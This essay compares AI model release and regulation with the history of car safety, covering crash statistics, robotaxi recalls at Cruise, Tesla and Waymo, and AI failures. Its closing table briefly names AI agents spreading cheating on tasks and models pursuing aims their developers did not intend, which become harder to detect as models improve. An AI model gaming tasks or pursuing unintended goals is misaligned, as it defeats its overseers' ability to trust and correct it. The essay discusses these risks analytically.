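OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and by the end of September 2026 OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 and decided to withhold it. If OpenAI skipped no numbers, it produced a new version about every seven weeks and went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in about a year. The last column of the table shows how many versions would appear at that pace between each law's proposal and the date it took effect.

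| Law | First proposed | In force | Months | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 7 |
| SB 53, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 14 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 14 |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 | 32 |

The European figure is an overestimate, because developers released models less often in 2021. But ChatGPT did not exist when the European Commission proposed the Act, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Enforcement took another year to begin.

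Legislators were quick by the standards of car safety. NHTSA proposed its emergency-braking rule in June 2023, and even the original deadline allowed more than six years from proposal to full effect. But carmakers typically redesign a model every five or six years, so a rule that slow takes full effect within about one generation of cars. New York's law took less than a third of that time, but OpenAI's models will have changed about 14 times over the shorter period.

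Counting from the proposal also leaves out the time between the harm and the bill. Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024. In October 2025 California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had campaigned for. It took effect in January 2026, 22 months after her son's death. In that time OpenAI's main model went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. More than a year and a half after the GPT-4o update, still none of the laws in the table requires developers to test for flattery.

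SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it sets no standard for how well the procedure must work. The laws in the table also set no minimum performance for models. Requiring a procedure therefore takes about two years, or a dozen versions. Requiring every model to pass a test, like the crash tests in NHTSA's standards, would probably take longer, because someone would first have to develop a reliable test.

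The number of versions matters less if a rule describes the harm instead of the technology. The 1974 seat belt requirement applied to cars that nobody had designed yet, and SB 243 applies to any companion chatbot, whichever model it runs on. Rules that require a particular safeguard go out of date much sooner. If a legislature in 2025 had required developers to check a model's actions one at a time, as OpenAI did, then by mid-2026 they would have been complying with a safeguard that no longer caught the problem.

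## What car safety achieved

In 1960, 4.26 people died in American cars and light trucks for every 100 million miles these vehicles travelled. By 2012 the rate had fallen 81%, to 0.82. At the 1960 rate, about 113,000 people would have died in these vehicles in 2012 instead of 21,696. Kahane estimates that safety features and wider use of seat belts cut the risk of death by 56% and saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The interpretation of both estimates depends on what would have happened otherwise.

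### How Kahane reached his total

Kahane started with NHTSA's estimates of how much each safety feature reduces deaths, most of which came from comparing cars built just before and just after makers added the feature. For each death in the federal records, he identified the vehicle's safety features and used the estimates to calculate how many people would have died in such crashes without those features, removing the newest one first.

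In his simplified example, 381 belted drivers die in frontal crashes in cars from 1999. Airbags prevent 25.3% of such deaths, so without them 381/0.747, or 510, drivers would have died. Belts prevent 42%, so without belts either, 879 would have died. Also replacing the steering column, which gives way under the driver's chest, with a rigid one from 1960 brings the total to 1,000. The three features saved 619 drivers, none of whom appear as deaths in the records of fatal crashes.

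Removing the features in another order would still give a total of 619, but would divide it differently among them. Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012. NHTSA's official figure is 12,174, the number of extra people who would have died in the same cars if everyone had left their belts undone. Kahane's figure is higher because he removes newer features such as airbags first, which leaves more deaths for belts to prevent.

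Kahane's baseline assumes that vehicles kept the technology of the mid-1950s and that nobody wore a belt. Under those conditions, 49,214 people would have died in cars and light trucks in 2012. Mashaw and Harfst found it hardly plausible that car technology would have stood still for forty years and that nobody would have buckled up. Their objection is a good reason not to read 613,501 as the number of lives that regulation saved. Kahane does not present it that way, since he includes features that makers added voluntarily.

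A fixed baseline is still useful for tracking whether the vehicles in use became safer. Kahane's index sets their risk at 100 in 1955. It fell every year from 1960, when it was 99.6, reaching 87 in 1983 and 44 in 2012. Between 1960 and 2010, the index fell by 54%. Over the same period, which saw great advances in medicine, the risk that an American would die of disease between the ages of 60 and 70 fell by 45%.

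### Dividing the credit

If safer vehicles took the risk from 100 to 44, other changes must account for the rest of the fall to 19. Kahane divides 19 by 44 and calculates that "everything else" alone would have taken the risk from 100 to 43, almost the same reduction. This category includes better roads, emergency care and campaigns against drunk driving. Interstate highways, for example, carried 3.7% of American traffic in 1960 and 24.3% in 2010, and have about half as many deaths per mile as other major roads. It also includes changes that nobody made for safety. The large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its most dangerous driving years, and there were more women drivers, who have fewer fatal crashes per mile than men.

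The two reductions multiply (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19), so the vehicles' share of the 81-point fall depends on the order of counting:

| Method | Effect of vehicles | Effect of everything else | Vehicles' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count vehicles last | From 43 to 19, or 24 points | From 100 to 43, or 57 points | 30% |
| Count vehicles first | From 100 to 44, or 56 points | From 44 to 19, or 25 points | 69% |
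| Use a logarithmic scale | Divided the risk by 2.27 | Divided the risk by 2.33 | 49% |

Vehicles cut the risk by 56% in every row, but that cut removes more risk from a starting level of 100 than from 43. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving each halving of the risk equal weight, whether it comes early or late.

Mashaw and Harfst concluded from an earlier version of Kahane's study that nearly three quarters of the fall in the death rate did not depend on technologies related to safety standards. The rate fell from 4.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002, a drop of 3.32. NHTSA estimated that without the safety features it would have fallen from 4.61 to 2.18, a drop of 2.43, or 73% of the actual drop. This method counts the other changes first and credits vehicles only with the remainder. Counting vehicles first, on the same data, gives them 58% of the credit. Mashaw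 and Harfst's figure is a fair estimate of how much of the fall would have happened if cars had never improved, but it is a poor guide to whether vehicles or other changes achieved more.

"Everything else" had reduced the risk to 51 by 1983, but reduced it only to 43 over the next 29 years. Vehicle risk halved in those 29 years, so vehicles account for about 80% of the fall after 1983 on a logarithmic scale. Some progress elsewhere does not show in these figures. Drunk driving, for instance, became a smaller part of the problem, but the number of older drivers grew and more people moved to outer suburbs, where they drove faster and more often.

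### What the standards caused

Safety standards may have contributed little to the safety of the vehicles they cover. NHTSA's 2004 study estimated that vehicle safety features had saved 328,551 lives by 2002, and attributed all but 44,483 of them to features covered by standards. But Mashaw and Harfst point out that manufacturers introduced all 18 life-saving car technologies linked to standards before the rules required them. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect. Nine of those 14 were covered by the first set of standards, which drew on existing standards.

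This doesn't show that the standards were unnecessary. Makers learn of a rule well before it takes effect, so some may have added a feature because they knew it would soon be compulsory. The standards also brought features to the new cars that still lacked them, which in the case of three-point belts was roughly three quarters.

In 2002 NHTSA had 43 active safety standards for cars and light trucks but could link only ten of them to lives saved. Seven of those ten, all from the early 1970s or earlier, accounted for 97.5% of the lives NHTSA credited to standards that year.

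Seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives Kahane estimates were saved, or 54%. The next largest contributions came from energy-absorbing steering columns (79,989), frontal airbags (42,856) and stronger door locks (42,135). The state belt laws of the 1980s would have achieved much less if only buyers who paid extra had belts. The most valuable effect of the early standards may therefore have been that nearly every car already had belts when those laws passed, even though most people had not been wearing them.

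### Whether deaths kept falling

The vehicle index kept improving until 2012, where Kahane's data end, but the overall death rate on American roads then stopped falling for most of a decade. These figures from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) cover everyone who died, including pedestrians and motorcyclists:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
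|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.34 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The rate for 2014 is still the lowest for any full year. If it had held, about 47,000 fewer people would have died from 2015 to 2025. Changes in cars cannot explain why the rate jumped by a fifth in 2020, because owners replace their cars far too slowly. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, attributed the jump to reckless driving during the pandemic, when roads were emptier and there was less policing, according to Streetsblog USA's *New report shows pedestrian fatalities drop but experts say not enough* (2025).

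Deaths have since fallen steadily. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, the second-lowest for any half-year. The full-year rate will probably be slightly higher, because the rate is usually higher from July to December. The improvement may be slowing, since deaths in the second quarter fell by only 0.2%.

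Other rich countries have done much better since the 1970s. The physicist Leonard Evans calculated that between 1979 and 2002 road deaths fell by 16% in the United States, 46% in Great Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia. British traffic grew about as fast as American traffic, so more driving does not explain the smaller American fall. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 6 in 1970 to about 0.5 in 2023 in Britain, and from 4.7 to 1.26 in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that road deaths per head rose by 22.5% in the United States from 2013 to 2022, while the median change in 27 other high-income countries was a fall of 19%.

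People in these countries drive broadly similar cars, often from the same companies, so most of the difference in death rates probably comes from how and where they drive. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear seat belts in 1970, 14 years before any American state did. Britain and Australia also used speed cameras heavily, and Australian police stopped drivers at random for breath tests. A country can therefore succeed in making its cars safer and still have more than twice the death rate of others.

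### People outside the car

American cars kept getting safer for the people inside them. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts deaths in cars and light trucks at 20,490 in 2025, about 6% fewer than in 2012. Americans drove about 12% more, so the death rate per mile fell by roughly 16%. The comparison is approximate because NHTSA changed its vehicle classifications in 2020.

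Pedestrian deaths, by contrast, rose from 4,109 in 2009 to 7,593 in 2022, then fell to an estimated 6,529 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 59% higher than the 2009 one, while deaths among everyone else on the roads rose by about 1% over the same period. In the CDC's comparison of rich countries, pedestrian deaths per person rose by 50% in the United States from 2013 to 2022 and fell by a median of about 25% in the others.

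Larger vehicles may be one cause. A low, sloping car tends to hit an adult's legs and tip the person onto the hood, while a tall pickup strikes the chest or head and is more likely to knock the person down. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) cites a finding by IIHS researchers that tall, blunt fronts carry a 43.6% higher risk of killing a pedestrian than low, sloping ones. The share of pedestrian crashes in which someone died rose from 4% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2024, according to the same report.

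Taller vehicle fronts can explain only part of the increase in pedestrian deaths. If every American vehicle had changed from a low front to a tall one after 2009, and nothing else had changed, deaths would have risen by about 44%. The real change in vehicles was far smaller. The economist Justin Tyndall estimated in 2024 that limiting the height of vehicle fronts to 1.25 metres would save 509 pedestrians a year, about a fifth of the increase since 2009. Most of the additional deaths also happened after dark, which taller fronts alone would not explain. The rise to 10.1% is weaker evidence than it looks because, combined with the number of deaths, it implies that pedestrian crashes roughly halved in nine years. Some of the rise may therefore come from changes in which minor crashes the police recorded or how officials sampled them. Jackson and colleagues also mention that some states reported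 more crashes on fast rural roads.

Even if vehicles caused only a fifth of the increase in pedestrian deaths, pedestrians had fewer ways than drivers to get vehicles changed. Buyers can choose a car that protects its occupants well, and for decades NHTSA's crash ratings measured only occupant protection. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, and buyers may even prefer taller, heavier vehicles because they feel safe in them. European rules have required new car designs to pass pedestrian-protection tests since 2005. In September 2024, 15 years after pedestrian deaths began to rise, NHTSA proposed a comparable test of how hard a hood strikes a pedestrian's head. The emergency-braking rule that the agency wants to postpone would also protect pedestrians.

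The records for pedestrians are also weaker. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national figures for how far people walk, so nobody can calculate pedestrian deaths per mile walked. The federal census of traffic deaths also leaves out deaths on private property such as parking lots.

Only 2,935 of the 613,501 people in Kahane's total, or about one in 200, were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Part of the reason is that someone strapped into a padded steel cabin is easier to protect than someone standing in the road. Feedback about harm to people outside the car was also weaker, though drivers' liability insurance pays for injuries to pedestrians, which gives insurers a reason to fund research like the IIHS study of vehicle fronts. Makers clearly moved faster to protect occupants, and largely fixed the weakness in corner impacts within about a decade of IIHS's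 first test.

AI also harms people who are not its customers, such as someone who loses money to a fraudster using a cloned voice. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering, users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. But a fraud victim may not know which company's model the fraudster used, and has no subscription to cancel in protest.

### Whether safer cars led to riskier driving

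In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that new safety standards had made cars safer for the people inside but more dangerous for people outside. He reasoned that drivers accept some danger to get somewhere faster, so they will drive less carefully if a crash is less likely to kill them. He used death rates from before 1966 to project what the rates would have been up to 1972 without the standards, and found that total deaths were about as high as projected. Fewer occupants died than he projected, but more pedestrians did.

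Peltzman was looking for a small effect at a time when much else was changing. By Kahane's later estimate, safety features prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because most cars on the road were still old. Millions of inexperienced young people were also starting to drive. A projection from earlier trends could easily miss a 5% improvement, or find an offset that did not exist.

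The following decades provided a better test of Peltzman's argument. Vehicle risk on Kahane's index fell from 87 in 1983 to 49 in 2007, and occupant deaths per mile fell by 44%. That rate would have stayed level if drivers had offset all of the safety gain by taking more risks. Pedestrian deaths, which Peltzman's argument predicts would rise, fell by about 45% between 1975 and 2009, even though Americans drove their cars and light trucks more than twice as far. Americans probably also walked less, which would explain some of that fall.

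These trends don't rule out a partial offset, since campaigns against drunk driving could have hidden one. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found better evidence by using differences in when states passed seat belt laws. Greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants and did not significantly increase deaths among other people. But it saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. One possible reason is that the most reckless drivers, who have the most to gain from a belt, are the last to start wearing one.

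Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, fit Peltzman's theory better. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and crashed about as often. NHTSA later found that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, and Kahane leaves them out of his total. Drivers can feel better brakes on any trip and adjust to them, but they don't notice a collapsible steering column until they crash. AI users can likewise see a model getting more accurate and may check its answers less often, so the remaining errors could do more harm.

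## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are AI systems already subject to a regulator that can order recalls. Their makers have released them city by city, studied their crashes and updated their software. They show how iterative deployment works when outsiders also keep records and can intervene.

American rules distinguish automated driving from driver assistance. Automated driving does all the driving in certain places and conditions, as in the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over.

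### The crash-reporting order

Carmakers' quarterly early-warning reports do not show whether a car was driving itself. On 29 June 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving either kind of system, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in 2025:

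| Type of crash | Deadline from May 2023 | Deadline from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| An airbag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle is towed away | Five days | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Any other crash with automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |

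NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year involving automated driving and 3,700 involving driver assistance. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

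Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so the data cannot show whose cars crash most often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that some makers receive data from their cars within moments of a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner complains. A company with better-connected cars can therefore appear to have more crashes.

Even counting crashes requires cleaning the data. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at IIHS reduced 1,692 reports of automated driving from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents on private land, those with a person driving and those that were not really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

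Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, noted that the agency also had to clarify what counted as "engaged" and as "notice" of a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while its rival Cruise recorded a remote one. A researcher who selected only cars with no operator would therefore get almost only Waymo's crashes. Tow-aways are also misleading, because companies tow driverless cars that cannot continue by themselves, even after minor damage.

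The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

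Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played video of the crash to regulators but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to update their software.

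Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without anyone at the wheel, so testing could easily have missed the fault. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police. Over five million miles, that would be about eight per million, compared with 2.4 for human drivers in San Francisco. Cruise never published the detailed mileage needed for a proper comparison, so outsiders could not easily see the poor rate while the cars were in service.

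The penalties for incomplete reporting were small. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators cost far more. Although the software repair had taken about a month, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

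### Tesla's update

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a part. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The investigators concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

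They also found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. Airbags inflate in only about 18% of crashes reported to police, so Tesla could have been unaware of most Autopilot crashes. The share of failures that people traced, a term in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, was low even though the cars had many cameras.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. It updated their software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. The update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention.

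In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, after finding at least 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes to expect without the update, so that count does not show that it failed. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. It had not announced a result by October 2025, when it opened a separate investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. Drivers had reported that a more advanced system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road.

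### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes it the best test of automated driving. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with what it would expect from people driving the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Fewer than expected from human drivers |
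|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |

These are the company's own calculations, but Teoh and colleagues found a similar result in 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to police, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

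Waymo's study raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to police, while the IIHS study removed minor incidents from Waymo's data for the same reason. The two studies still agree on injuries, which suggests that neither adjustment produced the result. In the IIHS study, though, the benefit varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes to show whether there was a benefit.

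Self-driving cars cause fewer injuries partly because some of them are empty. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang calculated that this explains about 42% of the gap between self-driving and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars cannot explain why airbags inflate less often, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser at NHTSA, however, found that robotaxis in California crashed several times as often per mile as ordinary drivers in 2022. Companies then had to report every scrape, so much of the difference probably came from minor incidents that human drivers would not have reported. This explains Waymo's rate better than Cruise's, which still looks high after the IIHS researchers removed such incidents.

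Philip Koopman, an engineer who worked on positive trust balance, objects to relying on averages. He argues that a lower crash rate should not excuse behaviour that would be negligent in a person, and that a safer fleet should not shift risk onto children or pedestrians. Waymo's latest figures show no sign of risk shifting onto pedestrians or cyclists, but his point about negligence applies to its cars' behaviour around school buses.

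### A repair that may not have worked

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta, where cameras on the buses recorded many of the violations. Waymo finished sending out new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

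Unlike most recalls, this one reached every car quickly, but almost a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Waymo reported no collisions, so the violations would not have appeared in its crash rates.

Waymo had meanwhile begun driving on freeways, but it had driven too few miles there for a useful comparison with human drivers. In November 2026 California's DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the DMV's reasons. Three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

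Days later Waymo announced two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. In July, NHTSA's head had warned the industry about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*).

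A good record on city streets was therefore weak evidence about freeways, as the earlier calculations on changing patterns of use suggest. The DMV could ban freeway driving while still allowing the cars on the streets where they had done well. NHTSA had no comparable standard for how an automated driver must behave. The federal government was still developing such requirements in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

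### How many miles prove a low death rate

Deaths are too rare to measure quickly. If a car causes λ deaths per mile on average, the chance of no deaths in n miles is exp(-λn). To find the highest rate that 95% confidence allows after a record without deaths, set that chance to 5%:

exp(-λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research institute RAND, used this method in 2016, when Americans suffered about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure quoted in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

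A company can now drive 275 million miles in service, though not in testing. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by early 2026. At that rate, it passed 275 million miles in July and had driven about 360 million by early December.

The calculation of that distance assumes that nobody has died, but at least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos in 2025. In one crash, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo. The Waymo may not have been at fault in either case, but both deaths count because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles.

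The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Two fatal crashes in about 290 million miles would be enough evidence that Waymo's rate was lower than that. Waymo had driven close to that distance by mid-2026, but said it had not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

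More frequent harms provide evidence sooner. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a gap far too large to be chance. But its totals combine many versions of the software. The company says dividing the miles by version would leave too little data, so the public record cannot show whether the newest version is safer than the one before it.

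### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Kalra and her colleague David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every scenario they tried, by more than half a million in many of them.

The number of lives self-driving cars save in a year is roughly the number of deaths that would otherwise occur, multiplied by the cars' share of driving and by how much safer they are. To see which assumptions matter, suppose for simplicity that there would otherwise be 37,000 deaths a year, close to the 2025 figure, and that the cars' share of driving grows by two percentage points a year after release.

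| What happens | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, improving to 75% over ten years | 103,000 |
| Release now at 10% more dangerous, improving to 75% safer over ten years | 101,000 |
| Wait ten years and release at 75% safer | 28,000 |
| Release now, but the cars stay 10% safer | 15,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, but a scandal after two years stops all use until year 15, when the cars return at 75% safer | 7,000 |

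About three-quarters of the advantage of early release over waiting comes in the second decade, because by then the cars already do a fifth of all driving. Whether the cars are safer than human drivers at first has little effect on the total, since few are on the road while they are at their worst. But it matters a great deal to the people those cars kill, who would bear the risk for others' benefit without having agreed to it. Kalra and Groves did not propose releasing cars more dangerous than human drivers.

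Continued improvement matters much more. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argued that widely used cars would learn faster because they would travel more miles. Waymo's record supports this only in part. Its reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles and still 82% at 271 million. Maintaining that reduction while moving into new areas is an achievement, but convergence requires the crash rate to keep falling.

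Loss of trust is also a danger. Teoh and colleagues point out that single crashes helped end Cruise's programme and Uber's. In Uber's case, a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Yet the public did not reject the whole technology, and Waymo grew rapidly after Cruise closed. The last row of the table is therefore pessimistic, though a company that hides evidence could make that outcome more likely.

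People who think delaying self-driving cars has led to deaths say that the public holds machines to an unfair standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the group's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect these cars to be "flawless" while accepting tens of thousands of deaths caused by human driving. The argument is strongest for a system with a record like Waymo's and gives little support to one whose maker has not published its mileage.

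A pause would also do little immediate harm. Four million miles a week is about 0.006% of American driving. At the national rate, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in crashes that kill about two people a year. Most of the harm from delay would come from slower growth later. Waymo also avoided the choice that Kalra and Groves posed, because its cars were already much more than 10% safer than human drivers by the time its service was large.

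### Where general AI differs

Robotaxi failures were easier to find and fix. Police and passengers could notice them, and cameras on school buses could record them, without the company's help. Human driving provided a standard for comparison. Permits limited the cars to certain roads, and regulators could demand repairs or revoke the permits. The companies also ran the cars themselves, so they could see how each one was used and update them all.

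Developers of general AI share this last advantage when they run models on their own servers, and they can release in stages, much as Waymo opened one city at a time. But a chatbot's users can move from cooking to medicine in one conversation, and no clear boundary separates the subjects it has been tested on from the rest. For many of its tasks, nobody has measured how often a person doing the same task would cause harm. Most countries don't require official approval before a chatbot is used for a new kind of work.

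Public incident databases cannot supply the missing data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to calculate an incident rate for self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database and found no statistically significant trend in the number of incidents or the number per mile. The per-mile figure divided incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. Such a database will be even less informative about chatbots than about vehicles whose mileage is known.

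In a 2023 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Cummings argued that self-driving cars and language models both rely on statistical guesses, which makes their failures hard to predict. She also argued that replacing a human operator moves human error into the software instead of removing it. Cruise's taxi fits her argument because it avoided the risks of drunk and distracted driving but misread a collision in a way that few drivers would have.

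Most general AI products are more like Autopilot than Waymo. Millions of people use them wherever they like, the maker learns of only some of the failures, and a person is supposed to check the output. Tesla could not make drivers pay attention, even though it could update two million cars over the air.

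## AI failures that repair may come too late for

After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the company could still correct its software before another car did the same. Some AI failures are harder to correct in time. It helps to sort failures by whether anyone notices the harm, whether anyone can trace it to a cause, whether society can withstand the first instance, and whether the repair still works in new situations and later models. The table starts with a failure that was fairly easy to repair, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

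| Failure | Do people notice? | Can they trace it? | Is the first harm bearable? | Does the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Within days | Yes, to the way OpenAI trained it | For most users | Yes, OpenAI restored the earlier version |
| Security flaws that AI finds in software | Often before any harm | Yes, to particular lines of code | Usually | Only if the patch is sound and users install it |
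| AI help with a biological attack | The attack, but perhaps not the AI's part in it | With difficulty | No | It comes too late for the victims |
| Cheating that spreads between AI agents | Yes, if someone reviews the work | Yes | Usually | Often not in agents that have seen the cheat |
| A model with aims its developer did not intend | Less reliably as models improve | Sometimes | Depends on what the model can do | Often only in situations like those in training |

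### Software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each program. Anthropic's public dashboard lists 37,966 possible flaws found by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

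Maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the Glasswing flaws reported to them, depending on the count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, which gives the status of each flaw. Another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that Anthropic counts 629 fixes because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report. He also noted that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

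The backlog is growing. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger grew from about 2,500 flaws on 8 September to about 5,300 on 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. This doesn't show that people are in much more danger. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and the ledger leaves out flaws that large companies fix in their own products. Some reports are also wrong, but checking them takes time that maintainers need for real flaws. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

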